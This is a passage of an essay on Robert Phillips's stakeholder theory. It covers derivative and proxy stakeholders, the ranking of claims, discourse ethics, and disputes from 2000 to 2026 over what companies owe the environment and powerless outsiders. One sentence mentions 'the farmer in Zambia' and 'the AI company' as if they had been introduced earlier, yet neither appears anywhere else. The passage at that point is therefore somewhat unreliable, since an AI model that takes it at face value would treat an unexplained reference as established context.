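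Activists who lack power may qualify through the third question. Phillips argued that if a company's normative stakeholders have an interest in the activists' cause, managers may treat the activists as stakeholder proxies. Suppose four retired teachers object to a quarry company's plan to dig up an old cemetery. They have no power to delay the work, but half of the quarry's workers have grandparents buried there. Because the managers owe the workers fairness, they have a reason to listen to the teachers.

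The word "interest" can mean either caring about something or having one's welfare affected by it, whether or not one knows it. Phillips seems to have meant welfare when he wrote that a local community may have a "vital interest" in its natural environment even if no activist speaks for it. In the 2004 article, though, a company may choose to look after the environment because its normative stakeholders "may care deeply about it". On either reading, the proxy's status comes from another party. The welfare reading covers more when the outsider is a river that the town drinks from, but it adds little when the outsider is a person in another country on whom nobody in the town depends.

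Phillips also compared proxies with people who practice civil disobedience. On Rawls's account, civil disobedience is a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. The protesters usually can't force the change, so they appeal to the majority's sense of justice and try to show that the government is violating principles the majority accepts. Activists who are proxies are in a similar position toward a company, because their influence depends on whether the workers, customers or townspeople come to share their concern.

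The comparison helps explain much activism. Campaigners often hand out leaflets at the shop door, where customers will see them, instead of writing to head office. But Rawls's protesters are usually citizens with their own claims against the government they defy, while an outside activist has no stakeholder claim on the company, however successful the campaign.

Rawls also required the protesters to appeal to justice. The proxy rule has no such requirement, and a normative stakeholder may care about a bad cause. Many white customers of lunch counters in the American South wanted the counters segregated, so a group campaigning for segregation would have qualified as their proxy. Phillips could reply that other moral duties forbid the company to give such a group what it wants. This is a good reply, but it means derivative status never shows that a cause deserves support.

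The table applies the questions to several groups around one imaginary manufacturer.

| Group | Company accepted its contribution? | Can it help or harm the company? | Does a normative stakeholder care? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Normative |
| Rival manufacturer | No | Yes | Not needed | Derivative |
| National newspaper | No | Yes | Not needed | Derivative |
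| Activists able to organize a boycott | No | Yes | Not needed | Derivative |
| Activists without power whose cause the town supports | No | No | Yes | Derivative, as a proxy |
| People far downstream whom nobody in or around the company has heard of | No | No | No | Non-stakeholder |

### How managers should rank claims

Phillips said there is no algorithm for dividing a manager's time and money among stakeholders, but he gave some rules, the main one being that normative stakeholders take moral precedence over derivative ones. This follows from his definition of derivative legitimacy. If managers have reason to heed a boycott only because it threatens the workers, it would be absurd to sacrifice the workers to please the boycotters.

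Normative stakeholders can take precedence without always getting more of a manager's time. If a competitor or an activist group threatens the company's survival, Phillips thought managers should spend as much time on it as necessary, and that the other stakeholders would generally approve. He compared this with a person who spends more waking hours at work than with her family, but who may still put her family first, since her job supports them. But someone who goes from one crisis at work to the next and never gets home may be confused about her priorities. Managers who neglect normative stakeholders for a long time should suspect the same of themselves.

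Putting normative stakeholders first doesn't settle conflicts between them. Suppose activists threaten to boycott a clothing company unless it drops a cotton supplier. Dropping the supplier would protect the jobs of the company's shop workers, while keeping it would protect the supplier's business. The activists are derivative stakeholders, but the workers and the supplier are both normative stakeholders, so managers can't use the rule to decide which of them should lose.

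For conflicts among normative stakeholders, Phillips recommended equity instead of equality, meaning that groups that contribute more should have more voice in decisions and a larger share of what the company creates. He admitted that managers have no easy way to compare capital, skill and customer loyalty. Still, the rule contradicts the common caricature that stakeholder theory requires managers to treat every group alike.

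The review essay *Fairness, Communication and Engagement* (2005) attributes a broader standard to Phillips's book, under which the benefits and burdens of organizational life should depend on each stakeholder's contributions, costs and risks. Suppose a worker in a chemical plant breathes the same fumes as a woman across the border who has never had any dealings with the company. His exposure increases what he can claim from the company in fairness, but hers does not, because risk affects the size of a stakeholder's claim without making anyone a stakeholder. Clarkson's idea therefore has a place in the theory, but only for people who already qualify by contributing.

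Shareholders get no automatic priority under this ranking. In 1991 the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster described a "stakeholder paradox", in which it seems essential for companies to care about other stakeholders for more than strategic reasons, but also illegitimate, because managers have special duties to shareholders. Phillips answered that nobody owns a company, and that it can be run without an owner, as churches, universities and nations are. He thought shareholders were important contributors and that companies owe them a great deal, usually in dividends or a higher share price, but that they have no special claim that overrides a company's obligations to everyone else.

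Many lawyers and economists would dispute this, and the comparison is not conclusive, because churches don't sell shares that give buyers a vote and a right to what is left after a liquidation. Still, Phillips could drop the claim about ownership and keep his main point, since even an owner can have obligations of fairness to people whose work he has accepted.

A proxy's place in the ranking seems to depend on which stakeholder cares about it, though Phillips didn't say so explicitly. If voice is proportional to contribution, a cause that matters to the company's largest investor will carry more weight than the same cause backed by a part-time cleaner. The cleaner may also have to choose between using her limited influence for the cause and using it to get better shifts. Managers therefore give an outsider's interests less weight, and the size of the reduction doesn't depend on how much the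 outsider stands to lose.

### The discourse test

Managers who know that a company owes its workers fairness must still find out what fairness requires. Phillips wanted this settled through discussion, and for that discussion he drew on discourse ethics, which the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made famous.

Suppose a furniture maker has always laid off its newest workers first. Under the principle of fairness, the company owes its workers something, but the principle doesn't determine the order of layoffs. The custom may be part of what the company owes them. To test it, the managers would have to put it to the workers, including the newest ones, and listen to objections. The newest workers might point out that they were hired for a department that is making money. If the custom can't be defended against such objections, the company should stop treating it as what fairness requires.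 Phillips himself used a decision at Cadbury's, the British chocolate maker, as an example of "communicative stakeholder management".

Phillips complained that managers often guess what stakeholders want, while someone in human resources speaks for the employees and someone in public relations speaks for the town. The test rules this out. He wanted managers at every level to talk to stakeholders themselves. Doing so brings problems to light early, but he also thought that the company owes it to people who contribute. He thought stakeholders who want a say should have one, but he neither required nor ruled out board seats or votes.

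His two rules about voice are hard to combine. Under the discourse test, a norm is legitimate if it stands up to discussion among all its parties. But under the rule of equity, those who contribute more have more voice. The largest contributors often also have the most bargaining power, such as a supplier that makes a part nobody else can make. If their views count for more, the discussion may end in whatever they prefer.

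Followers of Habermas have seen this danger. According to *Stakeholder Engagement, Discourse Ethics and Strategic Management* (Noland and Phillips, 2010), they count engagement with stakeholders as moral only under conditions that keep differences of power and strategic motives from corrupting it. Few meetings between a company and its workers come close to meeting those conditions. One way to reconcile Phillips's rules would be to give every party an equal hearing when they choose the norm, and let contribution determine only how much each party gets under it. But this would amend Phillips's theory, because he applied the rule of equity to voice as well as to shares.

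Phillips also seems to have included fewer people in the discussion than Habermas did. Habermas considered a norm valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a discussion, while Phillips required discussion among the parties to the norm. The difference has little effect in the furniture maker's case, because a rule about layoffs mainly affects the people who work there. It would matter a great deal if the company and its workers agreed to pour used solvent into the river, keep the plant open and share the savings. They could discuss the arrangement honestly and all accept it without the people downstream, who are not parties, ever hearing about it. Phillips thought ordinary moral duties still apply in such a case, but the discourse test would not protect the people downstream.

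### Outsiders without power

Phillips's definitions don't make every outsider a derivative stakeholder, so they don't require a company to pay attention to everyone it affects. *Stakeholder Identity*, the chapter in which he sorted the disputed cases, mentions two sources of status: benefits that the company has voluntarily accepted, and power. The proxy rule adds a third, the concern of a normative stakeholder. People who have contributed nothing, have no power over the company, and matter to none of its contributors are non-stakeholders, even if the company is doing them serious harm.

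This is easy to miss because Phillips naturally discussed the media, competitors and well-organized activists, the outsiders about whom managers most often ask for advice. All of them can make trouble, so the procedure classifies them as derivative stakeholders, and the people it classifies as non-stakeholders get little attention. Phillips called the category of non-stakeholders "vital", and he needed it to keep the word "stakeholder" from applying to everyone.

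Suppose the manufacturer in the table has been leaking a toxic solvent into the river for years, and families far downstream are getting ill. While nobody connects the illness with the factory, the families are non-stakeholders. Then a reporter writes about them and several of the company's engineers are horrified, so the families become derivative stakeholders as proxies. If they find a good lawyer, they also qualify through their own power. A few years later the engineers have retired and the lawyer has lost the case, so the families are non-stakeholders again, even though the leak and the illness have not changed.

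Mitchell and colleagues would probably have classified the families as dependent stakeholders from the start, provided that society regarded their claim as proper. Clarkson would have called them involuntary stakeholders. Both accounts include a category for powerless people at risk, so either would have given a manager some reason to look for them. Phillips's procedure would have given her no stakeholder reason to look, though she would still have had the ordinary moral reason not to poison anyone.

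How many people are non-stakeholders depends on how much concern it takes to make someone a proxy. Most employees and customers would be sorry to learn that a company was making strangers ill, and some care about all of humanity. If general goodwill is enough, a single employee who cares about everyone makes everyone in the world a derivative stakeholder, and the term becomes as empty as it was under the definitions Phillips rejected. To keep the category of non-stakeholders, he must require something stronger, such as the deep concern he mentioned in connection with the environment. In that case, people the company's workers don't know about, but would pity if they did, are non-stakeholders.

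## What a company owes outsiders: the first dispute, 2000 to 2003

The earliest dispute about outsiders mostly concerned rivers, forests and wildlife, which a company can ruin but which can't contribute to it as a worker does. Phillips and his co-authors' reply about the natural environment also applies to people with no connection to the company.

### Why a river is not a stakeholder

In *The Environment as a Stakeholder?* (2000), Phillips and Reichart criticized the broad definition that Starik had used to propose stakeholder status for non-human nature. A river qualifies under that definition because a factory can pollute it and it can flood the factory, but almost everything else qualifies too.

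They applied the fairness test instead. In his 2003 book, Phillips gave two reasons why the environment fails it: the company has accepted no benefits from the environment, and the environment has not voluntarily contributed anything. The first reason looks wrong for a paper mill that draws its water from a river. The mill's owners want the water, built the mill there to get it, and would have to close without it. Phillips can say that a company accepts a benefit, in his sense, only when someone has offered it, but then the two reasons amount to one. The river fails the test because it could not have withheld the water and gave nothing up by supplying it.

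This is a reasonable result for a theory of fair play, which condemns people who take advantage of other people's restraint. A mill can free-ride on the farms and other mills along a river, but not on the river itself. If they have all agreed to leave enough water for the fish, a mill that takes more than its share treats the others unfairly. The obligation protects the river, but the mill owes it to the other users.

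Being fair to a river is also difficult in practice. Phillips wanted the parties to a norm to settle its content by discussion, and a river can't take part in a discussion. Somebody would have to speak for it, and if two people claimed to do so and disagreed, there would be no way to find out which of them was right.

Phillips and Reichart argued that the theory still takes account of the environment through a company's legitimate stakeholders, an approach Phillips calls a stakeholder proxy in his book. If the mill's workers fish in the river or their children swim in it, the managers have a reason to keep it clean. This probably covers a good deal of ordinary pollution, because companies tend to do the most damage near their plants, where their workers live. It covers much less of the pollution that travels far from the plant.

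They added that stakeholder theory "has never claimed to be a comprehensive ethical scheme", so managers might have sound reasons to consider the environment that have nothing to do with stakeholders. Phillips had reasoned similarly about forced labor, which he thought wrong even though it falls outside fair play. In his book, he goes a little further and suggests that a company may have a duty "to not unnecessarily harm the environment" because non-human things deserve moral consideration.

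Something is morally considerable if we have to take it into account for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about what qualifies. Kenneth Goodpaster, who later described the stakeholder paradox, argued in 1978 that being alive is enough. Others require the capacity to suffer, which would include otters but not trees. A river isn't alive, so anyone who thinks it qualifies needs another argument. Phillips could therefore say only that a company "may" have this duty. He could have been more definite about people, because nobody in the debate doubted that they are morally considerable.

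### Would a consent requirement help?

Harry Van Buren (2001) thought fairness was not enough on its own. In *If Fairness is the Problem, Is Consent the Solution?*, he proposed to reconstruct Phillips's principle of fairness and combine it with the idea of consent from integrative social contracts theory. He expected the combination to affect how companies are governed.

Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee had set out that theory in 1994. They held that the members of a company, a profession or an industry can make many of their own moral rules. A rule binds the members only if they consent to it, and their silence counts as consent only if they have a real chance to object or leave. The rules must also comply with what Donaldson and Dunfee called hypernorms, principles so basic that every community has to observe them, such as respect for fundamental human rights.

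A consent test addresses a weakness in Phillips's account. Suppose the only employer in a town is a garment factory that pays its seamstresses in proportion to what they contribute but changes their shifts without notice. They put up with this because they have nowhere else to work. On a simple reading of proportionality, the company has met its obligation. A consent test would require the managers to ask whether the seamstresses could have refused. Van Buren cited his own article on the exploitation of Mexican workers and Nozick's essay on coercion, which suggests that he was thinking of cases like this.

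Making consent a condition for having any claim could also weaken the seamstresses' position. Simmons's story of Jones and the well shows that a person can owe something under a scheme he refused to join. Similarly, a company that never consented to treat its workers fairly still owes them fairness because it has accepted their work. Consent is therefore more useful as a test of the rules inside a scheme than as a requirement for the scheme to create obligations.

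Van Buren also cited a study of toxic waste sites around Boston. People who live beside a dump may never have worked for, bought from or sold to the company that runs it. Whether a consent requirement would protect them depends on whose consent the company needs.

If fairness requires consent only from the people who take part in a scheme, it doesn't protect outsiders. A company, its workers and its customers could all agree, freely and with full information, to bury the company's waste next to somebody else's house. Donaldson and Dunfee limited a community's freedom to set its own rules when its dealings seriously harm people outside it. That limit would protect the neighbors, but it is based on the harm to them and would apply even if the company had never asked anyone for consent.

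If the company instead needed the consent of everyone it puts at risk, each neighbor would have a veto. If 1,000 people live near the site and each independently has a 99 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Airlines put the people under their flight paths at some risk, and delivery firms do the same to pedestrians, so a veto for everyone would stop most of what companies do. Excluding small risks would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide which risks count as small, and the people who bear them would probably not agree on the answer.

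A vote is more practical than a veto. The town council might approve the dump in return for a new clinic, although the family closest to the site voted against it. That family has not consented in any ordinary sense. The rest of the town has consented for them, perhaps because it was too poor to refuse the clinic. When a risk crosses borders, there may be no council whose vote covers everyone exposed, and people who aren't born yet can't vote.

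A company could also ask what people would agree to if they were reasonable and well informed. This hypothetical consent can protect everyone, including the unborn, and the company doesn't have to ask anyone for it. But the company learns what reasonable people would accept by working out which risks it is wrong to impose, so the idea of consent adds little. The moral argument protects the neighbors, as it does with hypernorms, which bind a community whether or not its members have agreed to them.

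In Phillips's theory, obtaining people's actual consent seems to give them a claim to fairness that they did not have before. Suppose the company asks the neighbors for permission to dump, and they agree on condition that it monitors the groundwater. The company has now sought and accepted something from them, and they have given something up, so they look like normative stakeholders. A company that starts dumping without asking has accepted nothing from them, so under his principle it owes them no fairness. The principle therefore gives a company no reason to ask, and arguably gives it a reason not to. The duty to ask must come from elsewhere, most likely from the natural duty not to injure people.

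### Values that are nobody's interest

The sharpest criticism of this period came from Eric Orts and Alan Strudler's *The Ethical and Environmental Limits of Stakeholder Theory* (2002). They credited the theory with reminding managers that people other than shareholders have economic interests in a firm. But they objected that it deals only with the interests of the human participants in a business, while companies, they argued, must also respect some values that are not participants' interests.

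Nature was their main example. They agreed with Phillips and Reichart that Starik was wrong to count it as a stakeholder, but for a different reason. Stakeholders have interests, and they doubted, following the philosophers Joel Feinberg and Elliott Sober, that most of nature has any. Trees, mountains and salt marshes have no experiences, so nothing can go well or badly from their point of view. An individual otter needs food and can suffer. But species have come and gone throughout evolution, so it makes little sense to say that a species of otter needs to go on existing.

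Yet most people would think it wrong to exterminate a species for a slightly cheaper shipping route. If the species has no interests, the wrong can't be that its interests were harmed. Orts and Strudler acknowledged that people have interests in nature, including their own survival, but argued that the obligation to respect the environment goes beyond those interests. They borrowed a distinction from the philosopher David Wiggins, who held that people develop their values on a human scale, but that what they value need not be centered on human beings.

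They brought this argument against Phillips and Reichart's claim that human stakeholders can stand in for the environment, and they cited the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Alaskan fishermen lost their catch to the oil, and a theory of human interests can explain why that was wrong. But if the oil had also killed a colony of seabirds that no stakeholder knew existed, a theory in which nature matters only through stakeholders would not count those deaths against the company. The seabird example is not theirs, but it illustrates their objection.

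Phillips and Reichart could reply that they had explicitly allowed for nature to matter for reasons that don't depend on stakeholders. So the seabird example shows that the proxy route is incomplete, which its defenders had already conceded.

Orts and Strudler also worried about how managers compare values. They agreed with the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson that price is the wrong standard for some choices. Someone who chooses a spouse for the expected financial advantage is making a strange mistake, and putting a higher price on love would not correct it. Orts and Strudler mentioned the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision and which became the textbook case of a company weighing safety against cost. They thought that putting a higher price on what the company endangered would not be enough in such cases, though they didn't claim that costs are irrelevant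 to environmental decisions.

Orts and Strudler applied similar reasoning to the law. They cited with approval the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of American law. The institute allows that a state may weigh costs and benefits when it decides what to prohibit, but holds that a company should not repeat the calculation to decide whether to obey. Orts and Strudler accepted, however, that a company may sometimes break an immoral law openly and take the consequences, as a citizen may.

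This offers another way to think about outsiders' claims. Under the proxy rule, managers weigh an outsider's interests against others, and only to the extent that normative stakeholders care about them. If some values instead work more like a legal prohibition, managers can't override them, however many interests weigh against them.

Orts and Strudler thought that stakeholder theory also fails on topics that don't directly concern the people who work in a firm or do business with it. They had nature in mind, but the farmer in Zambia doesn't work for the AI company or do business with it either. Unlike a salt marsh, she has interests, and they are as strong as anyone's. A theory based on interests could therefore include her and leave out the marsh, as Clarkson's risk criterion does. Phillips's theory excludes her because it requires stakeholders to contribute, and the arguments about whether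 trees have interests don't justify excluding her.

### How far the two sides agreed

Both sides denied that the environment is a stakeholder, and both thought the broad definition useless for deciding who is one. Both also accepted that managers can have moral reasons that don't come from stakeholder theory. They still disagreed, partly about how much weight those reasons carry. Phillips and Reichart wrote that such reasons "might exist", whereas Orts and Strudler held that corporate decisions must take them into account.

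They also differed over whether the limit is a defect. A theory of promising doesn't explain why murder is wrong, and nobody considers that a defect. But a company code of ethics that covered only promises would be incomplete, and it would be dangerous if employees thought it covered everything morality requires at work. Whether Orts and Strudler's criticism succeeds depends on whether stakeholder theory is more like the theory of promising or the code of ethics.

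Phillips's book supports both comparisons. He presented stakeholder theory as a strong candidate for a theory of organizational ethics, designed for the moral problems organizations face. Poisoning the neighbors is surely one of those problems, so a manager who had read only this description might reasonably expect the theory to address it. But Phillips also described his work as only one brick in a larger building, and called stakeholder theory "far from exhaustive of moral theory". This second description is more modest and easier to defend.

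### "What Stakeholder Theory is Not"

Phillips, Freeman and Wicks (2003) then set out what the theory does not cover in *What Stakeholder Theory is Not*. They blamed much of the confusion on the breadth of the word "stakeholder", which allowed people to draw almost any conclusion from it. They compared their article to a controlled burn, which clears away undergrowth so that a larger fire has less fuel. Freeman was a co-author even though Phillips had spent years arguing against the definition that made Freeman famous.

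"What Stakeholder Theory Is Not" (2003) rejects both distortions by the theory's critics and misinterpretations by its supporters. Critics had claimed that the theory gives managers an excuse to serve themselves, that it is mainly about dividing up money, and that it requires equal treatment for every stakeholder. Supporters had taken it to require changes in the law, or to be a program for the whole economy.

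Phillips and colleagues also denied that stakeholder theory is a comprehensive moral doctrine or depends on any single one. The phrase comes from Rawls, who used it for a system of thought that covers all of morality without help from any other. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone's welfare, is an example because it applies to every moral question. Phillips and colleagues thought it wrong for a company to violate human rights or destroy the environment gratuitously, but they said the reasons lie outside stakeholder theory.

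According to the limited-scope reply, obligations to stakeholders are only some of a company's moral requirements. If a party is a non-stakeholder under Phillips's theory, the company does not owe it stakeholder fairness, but it does not follow that the company owes it nothing or may harm it.

This reply shows only that "she is not a stakeholder" does not imply "the company may poison her". To show that the company owes her anything, Phillips needs a further premise about duties that exist without cooperation. Rawls's natural duties give him a good one for people, but for rivers and species he has only the suggestion about moral considerability.

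The theory's rivals can give the same reply. Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that managers should make as much money as possible for shareholders, added that they must do so within the law and ethical custom. Phillips and colleagues pointed out this parallel, which helps them answer critics who demand that stakeholder theory cover everything, since nobody demands that of Friedman. But the parallel also revives Langtry's challenge to Evan and Freeman. If both theories leave the farmer to ordinary morality, she has no reason to prefer one to the other, and stakeholder theory's only advantage is what it offers workers, customers and other contributors.

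In a later handbook chapter on stakeholder theory, Phillips, Barney, Freeman and Harrison listed the article among several attempts to define the theory's limits and admitted that none had won universal acceptance.

### When duties conflict

Suppose a company makes fireproof fabric, and its fumes drift into the next valley. They expose 10,000 people there to an extra 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a fatal cancer, or about one death every ten years. The company can stop the fumes only by closing a production line and dismissing 40 workers, some of whom moved across the country because their managers hinted at long careers. The company owes these workers fairness, but owes the people in the valley only what it owes everyone.

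Phillips's rule that normative stakeholders take precedence over derivative ones gives a manager no reason to side with the workers. The rule ranks normative claims above claims that managers heed for the sake of normative stakeholders. The people in the valley have a claim of their own, based on a natural duty, which the rule doesn't rank.

Two remarks by Phillips suggest that the valley should win. In his book, he writes that the company "is precluded from" certain actions toward outsiders whatever their stakeholder status. In 2004, he wrote that running an organization gives a manager no license to violate the norms and standards of society, and that obligations to stakeholders are additional to these. On this view, natural duties limit what a company may do to meet its obligations. If you promise to drive a friend to the airport, you may not run over a pedestrian to keep the promise,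 and your friend can't complain of unfairness when you brake. Similarly, the workers can't claim jobs that exist only because the company is injuring somebody else.

However, the 2004 remark offers less than it seems to, because a society's standards can differ from natural duties. The law in the company's country may permit the fumes. If the valley lies across a border, the standards the company's managers know best may not cover the people who live there.

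Phillips and colleagues come closest to an answer in *What Stakeholder Theory is Not*, where they say that obligations to stakeholders do not take precedence in every moral question, even inside organizations. This rules out the view that the 40 workers' interests must always come first, but it doesn't tell a manager when other considerations should outweigh them.

Rawls gives little help here. In *A Theory of Justice* he said that there are no obvious rules for balancing natural duties against obligations, and he refused to say that duties always outweigh obligations. He did think it plausible that negative duties, such as the duty not to injure, weigh more than positive duties, such as the duty to help, where the two are clearly distinct. That supports the airport example. The case for the workers would be much stronger if the people in the valley were dying of a disease the company had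 nothing to do with, and the company could save them by spending the money set aside for the workers' pensions.

The fumes fall between these cases because they impose a risk but haven't certainly injured anyone. If the duty not to injure forbade every risk, the company could not send out a delivery truck. If it forbids only excessive or unnecessary risk, managers have to decide what is excessive, which they can hardly do without considering what the activity is worth and to whom. They would then be considering the 40 jobs in deciding whether the company has violated its duty to the valley. Phillips's phrase about not harming the environment "unnecessarily" has the same difficulty, since a harm may look necessary to someone whose job depends on it. Treating natural duties as limits settles the clear cases, but in the others the workers' interests help determine where the limit lies.

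Under Phillips's principle, the workers would also have a say in setting that limit because they contribute to the company, but the people breathing the fumes would not.

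## Powerless people and human rights: the dispute from 2005 to 2026

After 2003, critics pressed the question of outsiders mostly on behalf of people: evicted villagers, garment workers at the far end of a supply chain, and others whom companies hurt in countries with weak courts. These critics could also appeal to human rights, which are more definite than Rawls's natural duties. Every person has these rights simply as a person, and international agreements list them. If a company's guards drive a family off its land, the family can name the right that the company has violated.

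### Claims that rest only on a right

Appeals to human rights often get a company's attention. Van de Ven (2005), in *Human rights as a normative basis for stakeholder legitimacy*, attributed this to their claim to universal validity and to media interest in violations. But he pointed out that, under then-recent versions of stakeholder theory, a claim based solely on human rights doesn't make anyone a stakeholder.

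If an oil company's security force clears a hamlet to make way for a pipeline, the families are not normative stakeholders on Phillips's version of stakeholder theory, because they lost their land by force and so contributed nothing voluntarily. Like the families below the solvent leak, they could become derivative stakeholders if a journalist took up their story, but their right to stay wouldn't make them stakeholders.

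Van de Ven also complained that stakeholder theory has no criterion for weighing a rights claim against the claims of stakeholders. People generally think that human rights override a company's self-interest, so managers can't simply weigh the eviction against the cost of moving the pipeline. But moving it might also put some of the company's workers out of a job, and their claims aren't the company's self-interest. The managers of the fabric company also lacked such a criterion.

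He asked whether a company has a moral obligation to fulfil claims based only on human rights, and how such an obligation relates to what it owes its stakeholders. The answer depends heavily on what "fulfil" means. The hamlet in the pipeline's path wants the company to leave it alone. Another hamlet, thirty miles from the route, has no clean water and wants the company to drill a well. Both can cite a human right, but the second hamlet's claim is mainly against its own government, and it could make the same request of any rich company. If an unmet right were enough for stakeholder status, every company would have hundreds of millions of stakeholders. Phillips therefore has a good reason to refuse status to the second hamlet, but that reason doesn't apply to the first, which the company singled out by choosing the route.

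In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which John Ruggie of Harvard had developed over six years. Under them, states must protect people from abuses, including abuses by companies, companies must respect human rights, and both must help provide a remedy when someone violates those rights. The evicted families do not have to be anyone's stakeholders to be covered. Philosophers have also defended such duties directly. *Corporations and Human Rights Obligations* (2016), for instance, treats transnational companies as moral agents responsible for their own policies and practices, and answers objections to the claim that they have human rights obligations.

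So the first hamlet has a strong case against the company whatever stakeholder theorists decide. The critics thought a theory of how to run a company should itself include that case.

### Where a community ends

Local communities are an awkward middle case. In *Corporate Citizenship and Community Stakeholders* (2008), Phillips and Freeman explained the sources and limits of a company's obligations to communities and described the kinds of relationship the two can have. They also wanted to begin working out how stakeholder theory relates to "corporate citizenship", the idea that a company belongs to society and has duties like a citizen's.

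The two ideas give different reasons for the same donation. A brewery might help pay for the town's hospital because good citizens support hospitals, a reason that applies equally to the hospital in the next town. Or it might pay because the town supplies its workers, fire brigade and water permit, in which case it owes the money to this town in particular. Phillips's principle gives the second kind of reason, so the obligation extends only as far as the town's contribution. If the brewery's trucks keep people awake in the next valley, which supplies the brewery with nothing, those people have no claim of fairness against it.

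Whether the people in the valley belong to the community depends on where one draws its boundary. They are outside if the community is the town, but inside if it is the county, because they help pay for the roads the trucks use. A company that gets to choose will be tempted to choose the smaller area. It would be better to include whoever pays for the roads, wherever they live, but then the valley residents' claim would depend on their road taxes and not on the sleep they lose.

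Treating a community as a single stakeholder also produces odd comparisons. A baby born in the town yesterday belongs to a group whose contribution the brewery has accepted, while a woman in the valley who has listened to the trucks for forty years may not.

The limit is more serious when the company's product is armed protection. Heather Elms and Phillips wrote about this industry in *Private Security Companies and Institutional Legitimacy* (2009). In September 2007, guards from the American firm Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians at Nisour Square in Baghdad while working for the US State Department. The State Department was the firm's customer and so a normative stakeholder. The people in the square had no dealings with the firm.

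Elms and Phillips considered the responsibilities of stakeholders as well as companies. A government that hires guards, for example, can insist on rules about when they may shoot and can refuse to renew the contract of a firm that breaks them. The government's duties as a stakeholder would then give some protection to the people in the square, who are not stakeholders themselves. But this works only if the government takes those duties seriously, and a customer usually hires guards to keep its own people alive.

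Writers on stakeholder theory often cite Elms and Phillips, and Phillips's book, for the view that a company owes fairness to its stakeholders above all other actors. The limited-scope reply is especially important in the security industry, where a client's claim to good service doesn't entitle guards to shoot at a pedestrian's car to get the client to a meeting on time.

### Who draws up the list

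Phillips wanted a better way to decide who is a stakeholder, but Robbin Derry thought theorists should stop trying to decide this. *Reclaiming Marginalized Stakeholders* (Derry 2012) criticizes the search for "who and what really counts", a phrase from the subtitle of Mitchell, Agle and Wood's article. Derry argued that this search takes for granted a managerial perspective, in which the manager defines whose claims are legitimate, and that researchers who supply the definitions share responsibility for the effects.

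Derry's evidence was the lack of rights and protections for employees in marginal workplaces. Yet employees are the clearest normative stakeholders. If companies neglect even employees, counting the villagers as stakeholders may not help them much.

There is some recent evidence that companies use the vocabulary in the way Derry feared. *Constructing the convenient stakeholder in ‘best practice’ integrated reporting* (2026) analyses the language companies use to describe different groups in their reports. The reports present stakeholders as passive, in need of guidance and grateful for what the company does, and shareholders as influential people with rights. Company reports are a kind of advertising, so the study is weaker evidence about how managers treat either group.

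Phillips has a partial defense. On his theory, managers don't decide who the normative stakeholders are, any more than debtors decide whom they owe. If a company has accepted somebody's work, she is a stakeholder, even if a manager denies it. But a creditor can go to court, while a seamstress who thinks a brand has accepted her work can't ask anyone to enforce her status as a stakeholder. Phillips's discourse test doesn't help her, because it relies on discussion among the parties, and somebody has to decide who they are before the discussion starts.

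Giving up the list creates its own problem, since managers can't talk to everyone. One alternative is to let claimants identify themselves. The UN's Guiding Principles ask companies to set up or join grievance procedures that are open to people and communities they may have harmed, so the family from the hamlet can come forward without first passing a test of status. This helps people who know what has happened to them and which company did it, but people exposed to a risk that hasn't yet harmed them are less likely to know about the risk or which company created it.

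In *Marginalized Stakeholder Theory*, Rashedur Chowdhury (2026) took Derry's criticism much further. He argued that the mainstream theory focuses on groups that can influence companies and has never dealt properly with slavery and colonialism. He proposed that companies should seek marginalized people's consent from the start, and that these people should choose their own representatives. He warned that even treating marginalized and powerful stakeholders equally can hide the imbalance between them.

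One of Chowdhury's examples is the Treatment Action Campaign in South Africa, a group of people with HIV/AIDS and local activists who challenged 39 multinational drug companies over the price of patented medicines. According to Chowdhury, the companies didn't engage with the campaign until they risked losing substantial profits. Phillips's theory explains why managers should have paid attention at that point. Chowdhury objects that the patients' claim was just as good before they could threaten the companies.

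Chowdhury's emphasis on self-representation is also a problem for Phillips's proxy rule, which makes powerless outsiders depend on someone else's concern. Chowdhury thinks third parties often interfere with how marginalized people represent themselves. For example, garment workers may lose jobs they wanted to keep on better terms because a charity campaigned for a boycott.

Requiring consent raises the same problems as Van Buren's proposal. Chowdhury's category also doesn't quite match the people this dispute began with. He defines marginalized people by exclusion and unequal access to resources, because of factors such as class, race, gender and immigration status. A wealthy dentist who lives downwind of a badly run nuclear plant is not marginalized by this definition, but he didn't agree to the risk and may have no influence over the plant.

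### Two arguments from fairness

Most critics of Phillips looked outside fairness for a way to include powerless people, but Gibson (2017) argued that fairness itself includes them. *Regarding Marginal Stakeholders* defines marginal stakeholders as parties whom a firm affects but who have no actual or foreseeable influence over its strategic goals. According to Gibson, leading stakeholder theorists either deny that these people are legitimate stakeholders or assume that human rights or an advocate with leverage will protect them.

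Gibson thought neither advocates nor human rights were enough. Advocates have to find out about the victims, have some power over the company and stay interested, and none of this depends on how badly the company has hurt people. Gibson was concerned with cases in which the company has benefited, its actions have harmed identifiable people, and those people live where the authorities ignore rights or the law offers no real recourse. People in that position still have human rights but can't use them.

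If a company can ignore the victims' human rights because no court will enforce them, it can ignore their claim to fairness for the same reason. The best argument that fairness would still do better is probably that obligations to stakeholders, if managers accept them at all, shape ordinary decisions about budgets and suppliers before anyone has made an accusation. A human rights claim usually arrives as an accusation, and a company that faces no functioning court can wait for it to go away.

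Gibson's reference to the firm's benefit suggests a different kind of fairness from Phillips's. Suppose a company saves $2 million by breaking up old ships on a beach where nobody inspects the work. The oil ruins the catch of 300 fishing families, who lose $50,000 between them. Under Phillips's principle, the families have no claim of fairness because the $2 million didn't come from their cooperation. A duty to repair injuries would require the company to stop, clean up the beach and compensate the families for the $50,000. But it is also natural to say that the company profited at the families' expense and that keeping the remaining $1.95 million would be unfair.

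If that is right, fairness adds something to the duty not to injure. But the idea is closer to unjust enrichment than to fair play. Unjust enrichment is the legal term for gains that a person has no right to keep because they came at someone else's expense. The philosopher Todd Calder used a similar principle in 2010 to argue that people who benefit from structural injustice share the responsibility for restitution. A defender of Phillips could accept all this and say that the families have a claim to the money, not to a continuing say in how the company operates.

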